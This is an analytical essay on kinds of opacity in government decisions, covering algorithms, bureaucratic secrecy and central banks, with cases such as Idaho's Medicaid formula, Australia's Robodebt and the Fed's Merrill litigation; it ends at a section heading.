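# Kinds of opacity in rule by algorithms, bureaucracies and experts

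## What opacity is, and three reasons people cannot follow a decision

In writing about government and technology, opacity means that people cannot learn or follow how or why a person or machine reached a decision that affects them. Most recent work on the subject concerns algorithms, the step-by-step procedures, now usually run by computers, that turn data into a score, ranking or verdict. But opacity is much older than the computer. Tax offices, central banks, courts and scientific committees have long made decisions whose grounds most people cannot trace.

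A refused benefit claim can be opaque in several ways. Suppose a woman with a spinal injury applies for a disability allowance, the agency turns her down, and she cannot find out why. Maybe the agency scores claims with a formula that it will not publish. Maybe it has told her everything, but in a letter full of section numbers and medical codes that she cannot understand. Or perhaps a nurse filled in one part of her file, a contractor set the threshold and a caseworker copied out the result, so no single official knows the whole reason. If the agency relies on a machine-learning model, a program that derives its own rules from past cases, the company that built it may be unable to explain why her file scored low. It is at least conceivable, too, that the reasoning is sound but so far beyond human thinking that nobody could follow it, however long they studied it.

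From where she sits, all five look the same. The differences come out only when somebody tries to help her.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers mostly start from a definition of opacity as a relation between a process and a person, whereas everyday talk treats it as a property of the thing itself, as with frosted glass. In 2009, Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, proposed that a process is "epistemically opaque" to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". *Grounds for trust* (2019) interprets these elements as the steps of the argument that justifies the result. Knowing them takes both access to the steps and the ability to survey them, that is, to go through and check them. The applicant who faces a secret formula lacks access. If she has the unreadable letter, she has access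 to the steps but cannot survey them.

Taken literally, the "all" in Humphreys's definition makes nearly every computer process opaque to everyone, because hardly anyone knows every step of one. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, avoids this problem by asking what each person needs the knowledge for. His example is a bank that uses software to estimate the risk of a loan. The teller who types in the application needs to know the format for the date of birth. The colleague who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against her. An examiner wants to know whether the software has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a warning sign, and the engineer wants to know which internal variables the calculation depends on. The same software can therefore be opaque to any one of them and not to the others.

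Opacity is therefore a relation between a person, a decision process and a question about that process. The disability agency's software can be opaque to an applicant who asks why she lost, but clear to an auditor who has the code and a statistics degree and asks whether it scores men and women the same way. The auditor, however, may never learn why the nurse ticked a particular box, which the applicant knows from being in the room.

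The definition concerns what a person *cannot* learn or follow, so a decision is not opaque to someone who simply never bothers to read the letter, although the line is less clear for someone with two jobs and thirty days to appeal. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the decision. Engineers often call a model interpretable when they mean that suitably trained peers can interpret it. John Danaher remarks in *The Threat of Algocracy*, an article on government by algorithm, that this would be insufficient for political purposes. An expert who can follow the refusal may be a great help to the applicant, but the applicant still cannot follow it herself.

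### Four things that may be hidden

Opacity depends on what a person wants to know as well as on who she is, because at least four different things may be hidden. The applicant may not know that a scoring system exists. She may know that it exists but not know its rule. She may know the rule (say, forty points or no allowance) but not the reasons for it, such as why the threshold is forty or why living alone counts for five. Or she may know all of that and still not know which entry in her file caused her claim to fail.

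People can sometimes learn what caused a single result even when the algorithm is too complex to understand as a whole. In *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that they can still ask what-if questions, such as whether the result would have changed if the person had been a year older or had one conviction fewer. A reader replied under the post that in some systems small changes in the input produce large, unpredictable jumps, so the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000 of income don't show what would happen at $501. That seems right as a warning to an applicant planning her next attempt, but it is a weaker objection to Felten's narrower point about what would have changed this result. The bigger practical problem is that somebody has to let her or her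 lawyer run the model.

The opposite gap, where people know the rule but not the reasons for it, gets less attention. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that the legal rules they survey and the technical methods for explaining models deal almost entirely with what the model does. Someone who wants to judge whether the basis for a decision is defensible needs to know how people developed the model, including what they set out to predict, which data they used and what they chose to leave out. A perfect description of the points system would not tell the applicant whether the points are reasonable.

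Felten has a good test case for this, a credit model that counts the color of a person's socks because sound studies show that it predicts default. Nobody is hiding the rule or the evidence, but the customer would still feel that she had not received an explanation, because neither she nor the lender understands why sock color predicts default. This is a fairly deep case of opacity about the reasons for a rule. Felten also describes people who understand how an algorithm works and think it unjust, but say they want an explanation. They want a justification or a different rule. Their complaint may be the most serious of all, but it isn't a complaint about opacity, since they have followed the decision.

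### Burrell's three forms

Most writers on algorithms sort the causes of opacity with a typology that Jenna Burrell published in 2016. She distinguished intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that arises when machine-learning algorithms operate at scale. She also argued that each form needs its own remedy, and that people who conflate them will choose the wrong one. In *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher admits that he had conflated the three, then goes through them and gives a remedy for each.

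Companies usually say they keep their algorithms from competitors because the algorithms are valuable, and agencies say they keep theirs from the public because people who understood them would game them. Google has both reasons to guard the way it ranks web pages. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, people can undo it by changing the laws that protect it or, where full publication would do harm, by appointing auditors to inspect the algorithm on the public's behalf. Danaher compares such audits to the way regulators examine medicines.

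Technical illiteracy would keep decisions opaque even if every agency published its source code, because most citizens cannot read code. Nobody gains much from this form of opacity or defends it, and the remedy is education, or go-betweens such as journalists who can explain the technical material.

Legal reform and education cannot remove the opacity that comes from machine learning, because the model's internal logic does not match the way people reason. Danaher thought the only solution was to redesign systems to work without such mechanisms, and he doubted that anyone could still do this. Zednik is more hopeful about analytic techniques that make a finished model easier to understand, but accepts that some systems may stay opaque even after the most powerful techniques are used.

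### The remedy test

Burrell's point converts readily into a test. To find out which kind of opacity a person faces, ask what would remove it: disclosure, teaching, better tools, or nothing. Opacity that exists because someone withholds a rule or reason they could disclose is *deliberate secrecy*. Where others can follow the reasoning and the person lacks the training or time, it is *lay incomprehension*. *Inscrutability* is what remains even for trained people with full access. Applied to the refused claim, the test gives this:

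| Why the applicant cannot learn the reason | What would remove the opacity | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The agency withholds its formula | Disclosure | Deliberate secrecy |
| The letter is in jargon | Teaching, or someone to translate | Lay incomprehension |
| No one official holds the whole reason | Disclosure, once someone has collected the pieces | Fits none of the three neatly |
| The model's makers cannot explain the score | Better tools, if anyone can build them | Inscrutability, perhaps temporary |
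| No human could follow the reasoning | Nothing | Inscrutability, permanent |

The secret formula has a real counterpart in Idaho. An assessor there entered a disabled person's answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which calculated how much that person could spend on services that year. When lawyers asked how the state's Medicaid program (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) arrived at the amounts, it called the method a trade secret, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The lawyers sued, and within a couple of weeks the court ordered disclosure, which required no new technique or training in statistics. But even a simple remedy can be slow to take hold. In September 2023 the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported another ruling in the same case, in which a federal judge refused to let the state keep its procedures for a different assessment tool secret. The court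 had already ruled twice against other secret procedures.

The test sorts cases but does not show whether the secrecy was wrong. Even if an agency has a good reason to withhold a rule, the applicant's opacity is still deliberate secrecy. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that claims about gaming and trade secrets can shield self-serving decision-makers, and that courts and regulators should not take such claims at face value. They define gaming narrowly, as behavior that gets people benefits they should not have. An applicant who invents a symptom because she knows it scores well is gaming, but one who sends a new medical report because she learns that the agency ignores those older than a year is not. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that an agency does not have to publish everything or nothing. It can release its error rates,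 for instance, without helping anybody cheat, and it can show different things to applicants, the wider public and competitors.

The scattered reason is harder to identify, as a case from Arkansas shows. The state began to use an algorithm to set hours of home care. Around 100 people came to Legal Aid in a year, most of whom had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could. The nurses did not know how it worked either, and an outside vendor handled the software. The algorithm was not inscrutable, since it ran to 16 pages that a trained reader could follow, though they were tedious. The testimony also does not read as though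 the officials were hiding something. The department lacked someone whose job was to piece together how the system worked. Removing one kind of opacity often exposes another. If the department had mailed out the 16 pages, the people who lost hours would have been in the same position as the applicant with the jargon letter.

The remedy test and Burrell's typology, at least as Danaher presents it, classify messy software differently. Danaher says that software cobbled together by many teams on top of older code has a milder form of the same intrinsic opacity that machine learning produces. By the remedy test, it belongs with the Arkansas case, since patient people with full access could work through it. Danaher himself calls the job "extremely time-consuming" rather than impossible.

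The border between "better tools" and "nothing" is the weakest part of the test. Humphreys used the term "essential epistemic opacity" for processes whose relevant elements a person cannot possibly know, but Zednik points out that he meant practical impossibility, which depends on time, money and computing power. Better tools therefore move the border. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually every machine-learning system trained on large datasets is opaque, both in practice and in principle, in core aspects of its training and workings. Cofone and Strandburg think that writers often overstate technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, such as the characteristics of its training data. Both claims can be true, because a developer can disclose such facts about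 a model while core aspects of it remain opaque. Neither settles which row of the table the applicant is in. If every existing tool fails on her file, that is only some evidence that nothing would work, because existing tools would also fail if better ones were needed.

One case often mixes several kinds of opacity, as when a vendor guards as a trade secret a model that its own engineers cannot explain. Other cases are closer to a single kind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which expands Burrell's list to six types for the oversight of AI, gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that some US courts consult at sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker protects it as a trade secret, but according to Rost, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access.

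### Differences in usage

Burrell calls all three of her forms "opacity". Danaher, in the article on algocracy, uses the word more narrowly and distinguishes it from "hiddenness", the covert collection and use of people's data without their consent. The objection to hiddenness is based on privacy. Opacity, for him, means that a system works in ways inaccessible to human reason, and he objects to it because it undermines citizens' part in political decisions and so threatens legitimacy. His hiddenness differs from deliberate secrecy. If the disability agency quietly bought the applicant's shopping records, that would be hiddenness even if she could follow every line of the formula. He treats secrecy laws as one of the causes of opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead separates "shallow" opacity, a matter of power structures, from a "standard" kind that lies in the processing method and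 a "deep" kind that concerns the informational content of the data. Below, "opacity" covers all of these failures to learn or follow a decision, and "hiddenness" keeps Danaher's meaning.

*Algorithmic governance* (2020) reports that algorithmic governance has no common definition. Here it means public decisions made or shaped by rules or models run on computers. Danaher calls such a system an "algocracy". In an algocracy, algorithms gather and organize the data behind decisions and so limit what the people involved can do, much as prices do in a market and regulations in a bureaucracy. He uses the word neutrally and does not mean that computers have seized power. Idaho's spreadsheet qualifies, even though it involved no machine learning.

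A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions at nearly all thinking tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would also include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That lower bar may be sensible for lawmakers who want to act early. It is too low for the study of opacity, because the last row of the table depends on machines having thoughts that people could not follow, and there is no particular reason to expect such thoughts from a machine that only matches people.

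## Secrecy and scattered knowledge in bureaucracies

Offices kept files that outsiders could not read long before they used computers to score claims. Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist whose work most later research on bureaucracy builds on, thought that officials have an interest in keeping their files secret. He set out his account in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921/22. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021), he used "bureaucracy" to mean a hierarchy of professional public servants who follow rules, treat cases impersonally and earn their posts on merit.

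### Why officials guard what they know

Weber traces secrecy to the power that comes from knowledge. In *Bureaucracy*, he compares anyone formally in charge of officials, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, to a dilettante facing an expert. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Part of the officials' advantage is technical training, which an outsider could in principle get too. In another passage, which Healy (2006) quotes in *Official Secrets*, Weber adds knowledge that universities don't teach, which officials pick up from the cases they handle and the documents that only they hold.

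Officials then increase their advantage by hiding what they know and intend, which also protects them from criticism. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals, who face foreign opponents, and firms, which face competitors, have practical reasons for secrecy. Outside those areas, he thought it served only the office's own power. He called the *Amtsgeheimnis* bureaucracy's specific invention. English translations vary between "office secret" and "official secret", the wording in Harper's' *Weber* (2009). He wrote that officials also resist a parliament that tries to gather expert knowledge through its own inquiries, because a poorly informed parliament is weak.

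Weber's claim is about motives, and he supports it with historical examples more than with any test. Officials may also keep quiet because the law requires it, whether or not they want power. Italy's civil service statute of 1957 bound state employees to official secrecy, and Ramotti's *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age* describes secrecy as the rule in dealings between citizens and the administration until a 1990 law on administrative procedure. In either case the remedy is disclosure, since someone has the information and could hand it over.

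Weber wrote that a system of "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stands in principle behind every act of bureaucratic administration, because an official either applies a rule or weighs ends against means. If he was right, citizens who get past the secrecy will find a reason for the decision, but in the worst cases of bureaucratic opacity they find none.

### Shallow and deep secrets

Secrets are easier to challenge when people know they exist. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) develops a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her work but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow. She can ask about it, complain, or let it go. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she can do nothing about it.

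Governments contain many people, so Pozen, a legal scholar, treats the depth of a state secret as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sorts of people matter because colleagues tend to think alike. In his example, a few intelligence officers plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of government lawyers may change what happens, since assassination is illegal and their job is to enforce the law. Telling the public the day after the killing hardly makes the secret shallower, because it is too late for anyone to influence the plan.

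The Idaho formula for disability spending was a shallow secret, because the lawyers knew that the state was withholding a method and could ask a judge to order its release. An applicant who has never heard that a score exists cannot do this. Freedom-of-information law will not help her much either, because, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out to people who file such requests, it is hard to request information that one does not know exists. Disclosure would remove the opacity in both cases, but with a deep secret, someone other than the affected person, such as an inspector or a leaker, has to start the process.

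Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. The usual arguments for state secrecy are that it keeps information from enemies, lets officials speak frankly, protects privacy and saves money. Most of these arguments still hold if the public knows that something is being withheld. Ministers can argue freely in private even though everyone knows that the cabinet meets. The exceptions are plans that even a hint would ruin, such as the assassination plot, and they are a small share of what offices keep secret.

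### A test case: hidden audit triggers

In a 1999 article quoted in Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that citizens cannot evaluate some policies because evaluating them would defeat them. He proposed that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is open to public debate. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) gives his formula as "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

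Thompson's condition is stricter than the older test that philosophers take from Kant, which rejects a principle of action if it could not survive being made public. The Kantian test is hypothetical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it could leave room for actual secrecy. An official can apply it alone and decide that he passes, whereas Thompson's condition requires that other people have a say.

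Suppose a tax authority keeps its audit triggers secret, and one of them is a claim for home-office costs above a fifth of income. If the authority published that rule, people who inflate their costs would claim 19 percent, so citizens cannot discuss the trigger without making it useless. They can still discuss whether the authority should have secret triggers, what kinds of facts it may use, who outside the authority inspects the list and when old triggers become public. If a legislature has held that debate in the open, the practice meets Thompson's condition, and the triggers are a shallow secret.

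Passing the test isn't enough, because people who approve a kind of secrecy approve only what they can foresee. Pozen's example is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans expected the government to keep military plans secret, but hardly anyone could have expected the experiments. Similarly, taxpayers who accept secret triggers are probably picturing odd deductions. If one trigger is a foreign birthplace, it is hard to say they agreed to it. The public rule therefore has to limit what can go on the list of triggers, and someone independent has to read the list.

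Exceptions that allow secrecy also tend to grow. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), Dorota Mokrosinska's post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how the British government used a veto meant for "exceptional" cases to block the release of cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that disclosures of the most significant cabinet proceedings would, by definition, always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska argues that every new threat gives officials grounds for lowering the threshold, until necessity no longer limits secrecy. Her argument is persuasive for wars and emergencies, but it has less force against secret audit triggers, because tax officials face no emergency and a legislature can revise the rule every year.

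The argument for secrecy also applies to fewer of the triggers than a tax authority is likely to claim. One trigger might be a gap between the interest a taxpayer declares and the interest her bank reports. She can avoid it only by declaring the interest, which is what the authority wants, so publishing the trigger would do no harm and might do some good. Secrecy is useful only for triggers that suggest cheating but are not cheating themselves, such as the home-office share. Chinen makes a related point about intelligence work, where the need to protect a method varies with how much outsiders already know about it. The same may be true of audit triggers, since tax advisers presumably know a fair amount about them.

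The strongest defense of hidden triggers, though, is that a trigger only decides whose return gets a closer look. The audit determines what the taxpayer owes, and during it she can see the claim against her and answer it. This defense would fail if the flag alone determined what she owed.

### Opacity that nobody intends

In 1980 Thompson also described the "problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He was writing about blame, but the same division of labor also scatters the explanation for the decision among those officials.

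In the refused disability claim, the nurse can explain why she wrote that the applicant dresses herself with some help, and the contractor and the caseworker can each account for their own part. None of them can explain why the woman has no allowance, because each knows only part of the answer. Their records may also be held separately by a clinic, a company and an agency, none of which has the right to open the others' files. Knowledge is scattered here as a by-product of splitting work among specialists, not by a design to keep her ignorant. Weber thought this division of work was why bureaucracy beat every rival form of organization.

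Front-line discretion adds to the problem. Published rules might tell the nurse to choose between "some help" and "substantial help", but she may have to decide in a few seconds after a tiring morning, and another nurse might have ticked the other box. The rule is public and the form is in the file, but nobody wrote down the judgment that decided the claim.

Disclosure alone does not solve this problem. Ramotti distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders look in and obtain documents, from "reasoned" transparency, in which the administration gives its reasons. She treats the two as linked, because an administration must disclose the basis of a decision before it can explain it. But an administration can release documents without giving reasons. The applicant could have every request granted and receive three bundles of documents that don't contain the reason she was refused.

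Like the people in Arkansas, she needs someone whose job is to put the reason together and who has the authority to demand the pieces. If the missing piece is a judgment, even that comes too late, because months afterward the nurse can only reconstruct what she must have been thinking. The only real remedy is for the nurse to write a sentence giving her reason at the time. So for bureaucracies the remedy test needs one more entry, better record-keeping, which is not quite the same as disclosure, teaching or a better tool.

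Officials can also use scattered knowledge as an excuse, since "nobody here knows" is a convenient answer. A court order usually shows whether an office was keeping a secret or its knowledge was scattered, because a secret turns up in a document, while scattered knowledge leaves the court with witnesses like the Arkansas managers, who testified that they could not explain their own system.

### Italy's algorithms

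*The Machinery of Government*, Diletta Huyskes's account of how Italian public bodies use algorithms, describes both kinds of opacity. In her fieldwork between 2022 and 2024, she approached 35 people. The 14 who agreed to an interview included civil servants, technologists, lawyers and people at private suppliers. She also attended seven conferences and workshops and read replies to freedom-of-information requests made by Privacy Network, a digital rights group whose advocacy team she had led.

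Some of what Huyskes found is ordinary secrecy. Italian law lets public bodies refuse a request for a document if disclosure would endanger certain interests, including the orderly conduct of inspections, which would cover the tax authority's triggers. Huyskes objects that the person asking cannot check whether the danger is real without seeing the document. Other bodies refused to release their data protection assessments, saying the assessments contained personal data. An informant at the Italian data protection authority told her that in many such cases the body had never done an assessment.

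Other replies look more like ignorance than concealment. One major agency answered that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems", although computer systems run on algorithms. According to the same informant, many administrations buy software without realizing that it contains an algorithm. Their officials can then sincerely but wrongly tell a citizen that they use none. In Pozen's terms, such an algorithm is about as deep as a secret can be, except that the office does not know it is keeping one.

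Huyskes concludes that opacity comes at least as much from the institution as from the technology. The best evidence is that most of the Italian systems are simple formulas and rules put into code, so their opacity cannot come from mathematics that is too hard to follow.

Her main case is the *Buona Scuola* ("good school") reform of 2015, under which the education ministry moved about 100,000 teachers from insecure contracts into permanent posts. An algorithm was supposed to match them to schools by their scores and preferences. It sent many of them across the country, mostly from south to north, and sometimes favored teachers with lower scores and less experience. Teachers could not find out how it had calculated the results, and many went to court. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio, the region around Rome, ruled that the ministry had been wrong to leave the decisions to a program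 whose output no human had checked. Experts reported to the court that the program was confusing and redundant, used two programming languages, one of them very old, and mishandled its input data.

So trained people with access could follow the program well enough to say what was wrong with it, which rules out inscrutability by the remedy test. In 2022 the ministry answered two requests from Privacy Network by releasing the full documentation, including the code, a release Huyskes calls unprecedented in Italy. But the ministry still allocates teachers by algorithm, and Huyskes cites reports of continuing errors. One teacher told her that she had ranked in the first tier and got a part-time post, while lower-scoring colleagues got full-time ones. The code may well contain the explanation, but the teacher would still need someone to find it and apply it to her case.

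Huyskes's fourteen interviews are enough to conclude that at least one office probably does not know what its software does, but not how common such offices are. The interviewees' account of how suppliers and missing expertise cause this ignorance can be checked elsewhere. Huyskes began with three well-placed contacts and found the others by referral, so her interviewees may belong to the same circle and share its opinions. Much of the evidence on unaware officials comes from one informant at the data protection authority, who sees administrations from the outside and presumably mostly when something has gone wrong.

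The refusals, which she also counts as a sign of institutional opacity, are weaker evidence. People turn down interviews because they are busy, because their employer forbids it, or because the researcher has campaigned on the subject, so 21 refusals out of 35 would not be surprising in an open administration either. She is frank about her advocacy role and calls the research a partial failure. The claim that the systems are simple is more convincing than the interviews because it does not depend on who agreed to talk.

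### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, but it still baffled the people it targeted. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not produce evidence such as old payslips, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights (Australia pays benefits every two weeks) and calculated a debt from the average.

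Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 with no income. She reports everything correctly. The system averages her yearly income of 13,000 dollars to 500 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the income test reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above 150 a fortnight (the real rules were different, but worked along these lines). The system then calculates that she should have lost half of 350 dollars, or 175, in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of 2,275 dollars, although she owes nothing.

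Averaging can also understate a debt. A man with no income while off benefit, who then earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights on benefit and reports none of it, has the same yearly total. The system would bill him the same 2,275 dollars. His true debt is half of 850 dollars, or 425, for each of the 13 fortnights, which comes to 5,525. These two people can't be told apart by their yearly totals, so no improvement to the formula could have fixed the error. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but few people who move on and off benefits do.

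The mismatch between two sets of figures was a reasonable trigger for a closer look, and officials had used it that way before, checking with employers or asking for records. Robodebt treated the mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Hidden audit triggers are defensible because they only prompt an investigation, and Robodebt removed that step.

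When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in June 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from around 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. It had collected about 751 million of that from around 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

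The early letters asked people to confirm an income figure without making clear that the system would average it, so claimants who could have done the calculation in a minute did not know which one to do. One more sentence in the letter would have fixed that. The knowledge was also scattered. The tax office had the yearly totals, the benefits agency had the fortnightly reports, and claimants had their payslips, if they had kept them.

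Some officials did know about the legal problem. The Royal Commission heard that in 2014 lawyers in the department responsible for benefits law had advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention this advice. No claimant could have discovered the problem from the formula, however well she understood the arithmetic. It became public largely because courts, and then the commission, could demand the files.

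## Central banks: from secrecy to explanation and partly back

Courts in Idaho and Australia made officials hand over what the people affected needed to see, but courts don't always do this. In 1975 a law student sued the US central bank for a document it was withholding. He won twice but finally lost, because a judge decided that the court could not weigh the bank's reasons for secrecy.

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by steering short-term interest rates, and so affects what people pay for a mortgage and how easily they find work. In the United States, the central bank is the Federal Reserve, or Fed, and its Federal Open Market Committee decides on interest rates.

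### A law student asks for the directive

In the 1970s the committee ended its meetings by writing a directive to the manager in New York who bought and sold government securities for it. Buying securities puts money into the banking system and pushes short-term interest rates down, and selling does the reverse. The directive set ranges for the growth of money and for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. A trader who knew the ranges could guess when the manager would step in. The committee published each directive only after about 90 days, after a newer one had replaced it.

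David Merrill, a student at Georgetown University Law Center, asked for the records in March 1975 under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release documents unless an exemption applies. Marvin Goodfriend, an economist and vice president at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reconstructed the case from the court papers in *Monetary Mystique* (1986). In Pozen's terms, the directive was a shallow secret, because Wall Street knew it existed and firms paid professional "Fed watchers" to guess what was in it.

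A Fed governor refused the request, and Merrill sued. In March 1976 the district court ruled that the committee had to release its policy records, including the directive, within one business day. The court added that if the committee needed secrecy, Congress would have to say so. This is close to Thompson's condition that the public must be able to debate the decision to keep a secret. An appeals court also ruled for Merrill.

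Merrill had also asked for the Memoranda of Discussion, detailed minutes that the committee had kept since 1936, and the court had ordered the release of their factual parts. Two months after that ruling, the committee voted to stop keeping them. Goodfriend reports no motive, but the timing suggests that the ruling may have prompted the vote. Courts can only order the release of records that exist, so officials who expect to lose in court can respond by writing less down. At the meeting where it voted to end the memoranda, the committee also agreed to publish its policy records sooner, a few days after the following meeting.

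The Fed then told the Supreme Court that immediate release would raise the government's borrowing costs. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the justices compared the directive to an order the government gives its broker. They allowed a short delay if immediate release would "significantly harm the Government's monetary functions or commercial interests", and sent the case back to the district court to decide whether it would.

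Merrill filed statements by six experts, among them Milton Friedman, who thought prompt release would do good. Fed officials said under oath that it would do harm. In June 1981 the judge ruled for the Fed. He concluded that the experts disagreed about economic theory, and perhaps about the right monetary policy, rather than about facts "in any objective sense". He reasoned that Congress had entrusted such judgments to the committee and that the court lacked the expertise to replace them with its own or those of Merrill's experts.

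The Idaho judge could order the release of the spending formula without knowing whether it was a good one. In Merrill's case, however, the Supreme Court had made release depend on a forecast of economic harm, so the judge had to assess the economics or defer to someone who could. Deferring was a defensible reading of the law, but it meant that the committee in effect judged its own claim to secrecy, because the court lacked the expertise to check it.

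### The Fed's reasons and Goodfriend's answers

The Supreme Court's question forced the Fed to defend its secrecy in detail for the first time. Its officials argued that only large speculators would profit from a published directive, since about 25 dealers routinely traded with the Fed and small investors did not. Goodfriend disagreed, arguing that competition reduces the profit from Fed watching until it only covers the cost, while security prices pass some of the information on to everyone else. Traders who pay for Fed watchers therefore end up no better off than those who don't. In his analysis, publishing the directive would make prices more informative and free the watchers for other work.

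Officials also feared that traders would misread the directive, because it was full of phrases like "moderate growth in monetary aggregates". Goodfriend's answer was to write it more clearly. Traders would react to something anyway, and without the directive they reacted to speeches and the weekly money figures. Elsewhere in the case, a Fed governor worried that the whole market would move "with a single purpose based on accurate knowledge". It is hard to hold both fears about the same document, though each might be right in a different month.

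In support of the argument about borrowing costs, which had impressed the Supreme Court, Fed staff estimated that sharper swings in interest rates would make dealers demand higher yields and could cost the Treasury up to 300 million dollars a year, or roughly 0.08 percentage points of interest on about 350 billion dollars of debt. Goodfriend replied that withholding information makes traders' forecasts worse, which raises the risk of holding government debt and with it the yield. He granted that the manager could buy a little more cheaply if dealers did not anticipate his purchases. But that gain comes from misleading the dealers, which also makes their forecasts worse.

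The committee also did not want to commit itself. Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chair, wrote to a congressman in 1984 that markets would like the Fed to tell them what will happen, but that it cannot because its actions depend on events it cannot foresee. Goodfriend doubted that this was the real obstacle, since traders price contracts with much more complicated conditions. He suspected that publication would make it easier for the public to compare results with intentions, which would make the argument about policy more heated. He wrote that secrecy might usefully shield the Fed from short-term political pressure, but that nobody can verify this while the secrecy lasts.

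The Fed's remaining reason for secrecy was that uncertainty smoothed interest rates. If traders guess differently about what the Fed is doing, their reactions partly cancel out. Goodfriend cited work by Michael Dotsey, who found that secrecy could steady the federal funds rate but made it harder for the market to forecast. Goodfriend added that if the committee wanted a smooth rate, it could fix one at each meeting and hold it until the next.

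In *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency* (2022), a chapter in a volume honoring Goodfriend, the economist Lars Svensson wrote that Goodfriend had "completely demolished" the committee's arguments. Goodfriend was more careful, calling the theoretical arguments inconclusive and putting the burden of proof on secrecy because it is hard to reconcile with democracy. He also assumed that traders form expectations rationally and use information efficiently, and the judge had declined to rule on theories of that kind. I would expect a Fed lawyer in 1981 to have objected to these assumptions.

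### An art for initiates, and the uses of vagueness

In 1981 Karl Brunner, an economist who had studied central banks for decades, described the mystique that had protected them. People treated central banking as "an esoteric art" that only an initiated elite could practice, and whose insights nobody could put into intelligible words. If that were true, central banking would be inscrutable in the sense used here. The Merrill papers are good evidence that it mostly was not, because once a court demanded reasons, officials wrote them out at length and other economists disputed them point by point. An experienced official may still have a feel for markets that she cannot fully explain, but the committee could always have published the directive.

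Besides withholding documents, central bankers developed a subtler practice called constructive ambiguity, in which an authority is deliberately vague about what it will do. The usual example is a central bank that won't say whether it would rescue a failing bank, so that banks don't take risks expecting help.

Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer showed how vagueness about interest rates and money could benefit a central bank in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (1986). In their model, the bank dislikes inflation but values surprise inflation, because firms produce more for a while when prices rise faster than people expected. How much the bank values a surprise drifts as political pressures change, and the public can only infer it from the growth of money. The bank can choose to control money loosely, so that actual growth equals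 its target plus random noise.

Suppose that money has been growing at 4 percent a year and the bank, now keener on jobs, raises its target to 6. With exact control, people are surprised by 2 points in the first year and expect 6 percent from then on. With loose control, the 6 might be an accident, so people move their forecast only part of the way, say by 40 percent of the gap. They expect 4.8 percent in the second year and about 5.3 in the third, which leaves surprises of 1.2 and then roughly 0.7 points. When the bank later turns strict, people are slow to believe that too, and money grows more slowly than they expect. But by then the bank cares less about output, so loose control still benefits it by allowing larger positive surprises when it most wants them.

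Cukierman and Meltzer's argument that a central bank might prefer to be vague holds only if the bank's aims persist from year to year, it cares much more about the present than the future, and the public cannot see its aims. Goodfriend questioned the last condition, since the bank's aims should be no mystery if they match society's, and it is hard to see why society should welcome the secrecy if they don't. Cukierman and Meltzer explain why a bank might prefer vagueness much better than they explain why citizens should accept it.

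### Opening up, from 1994

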